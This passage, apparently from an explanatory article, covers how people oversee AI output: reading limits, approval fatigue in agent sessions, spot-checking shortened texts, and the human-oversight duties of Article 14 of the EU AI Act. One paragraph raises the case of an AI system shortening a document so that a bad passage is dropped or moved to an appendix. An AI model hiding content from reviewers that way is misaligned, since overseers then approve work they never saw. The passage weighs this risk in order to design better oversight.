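Organisations can also give reviewers less to read. The reviewer with 30 minutes could read every word of a document limited to 7,500 words. Similar advice for software teams is never to review more than 400 lines of code at a time. But shortening a text may improve understanding only slightly if people would have read all of it anyway, since halving the phone contract hardly changed the scores of people who were paid to answer questions about it.

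A length limit also lets the author choose what to leave out. An AI system that must cut 50,000 words to 7,500 drops 85 per cent of the text, and a bad passage may be in the part it drops, or the author could move it to an appendix. One remedy is to keep the full version and check random passages of it against the short one to see whether the short version can be trusted.

Asking for fewer approvals might help more. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less often late in a session than early on. If habituation caused the difference, removing routine prompts would make people more careful with the remaining ones. The company's users also rejected plans far more often than individual actions, so reviewing plans may be a better use of their attention. But an organisation should be careful about dropping an approval just because reviewers never refuse. Police officers, for example,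 may submit sound applications partly because they know that a judge will see them.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or that serve as safety components in products like lifts. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

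These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law that took effect that July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. A second person helps only if they check for themselves. If two reviewers each read a random 15 per cent of a long document, the chance that at least one of them finds a single bad passage is 28 per cent. If the second relies on the first, the chance stays at 15 per cent.

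Article 14 probably doesn't cover most of the contracts, reports and code that AI systems write, because these are not put to high-risk uses. Where it applies, it requires that overseers be able to understand the system and reject its output, but it sets no minimum reading time and doesn't require measuring how many faults they catch. A company could therefore appoint trained overseers with full power to reject output and still not know whether they read what they approve.
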